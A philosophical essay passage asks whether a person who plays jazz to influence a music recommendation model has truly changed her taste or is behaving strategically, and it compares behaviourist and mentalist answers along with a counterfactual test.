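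One view is that no fact then separates Ana's strategy from her taste. If preferences are only a way of describing what people do, as behaviourists hold, then liking jazz and playing it for effect can differ only in what she does when she feels unobserved, and Ana always believes she is observed. We could ask what she would play without that belief, but it is so central to her that losing it would change her in many other ways. She might be calmer, more trusting, or less interested in music. What she would play depends on which of these changes we imagine, and nothing about the actual Ana determines which imagined playlist shows her taste.

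The opposing view is that her reasons still distinguish a real change of taste from a strategic one. A mentalist will say there is a real difference in her mind between playing the record for the music and playing it for what the model will do, even if she never gets a chance to act on one reason without the other.

Her reasons should also make some difference to her behaviour. Ana can believe that the model always records what she plays without believing that it always responds in the same way. If the service announces that jazz will no longer affect her recommendations, she has a reason to go back to ballads if she was playing jazz to steer them, but not if she likes jazz. This is so even if she feels as closely watched as before. Listeners studied by Cen and colleagues behaved somewhat like this when they changed how often they used the "like" button depending on what they had heard about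 the algorithm. So the test is still possible when Ana can't get away from the model, as long as she will believe something about how it works.

To defend the view that there is no fact about whether a change of taste is real or strategic, we therefore have to imagine an even stranger person, who believes that everything counts and distrusts every announcement about how it counts. An outsider might never discover why she plays jazz, but she may know whether she waits for the piano to come in or is relieved when the record ends, and it would be hard to persuade her that these are the same. For most people in this position, the view that their reasons distinguish a strategic change from a real one seems better.

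The test works less well when a person has both reasons. If Ana enjoys a jazz record enough to play it with no model tracking what she plays, but would also play it to influence the model if she didn't enjoy it, both reasons are real. And after years of imagining an audience, part of what she enjoys may be the thought of how the record will look in her history. She would lose some of that pleasure if the model vanished, and she might not be able to predict how much.
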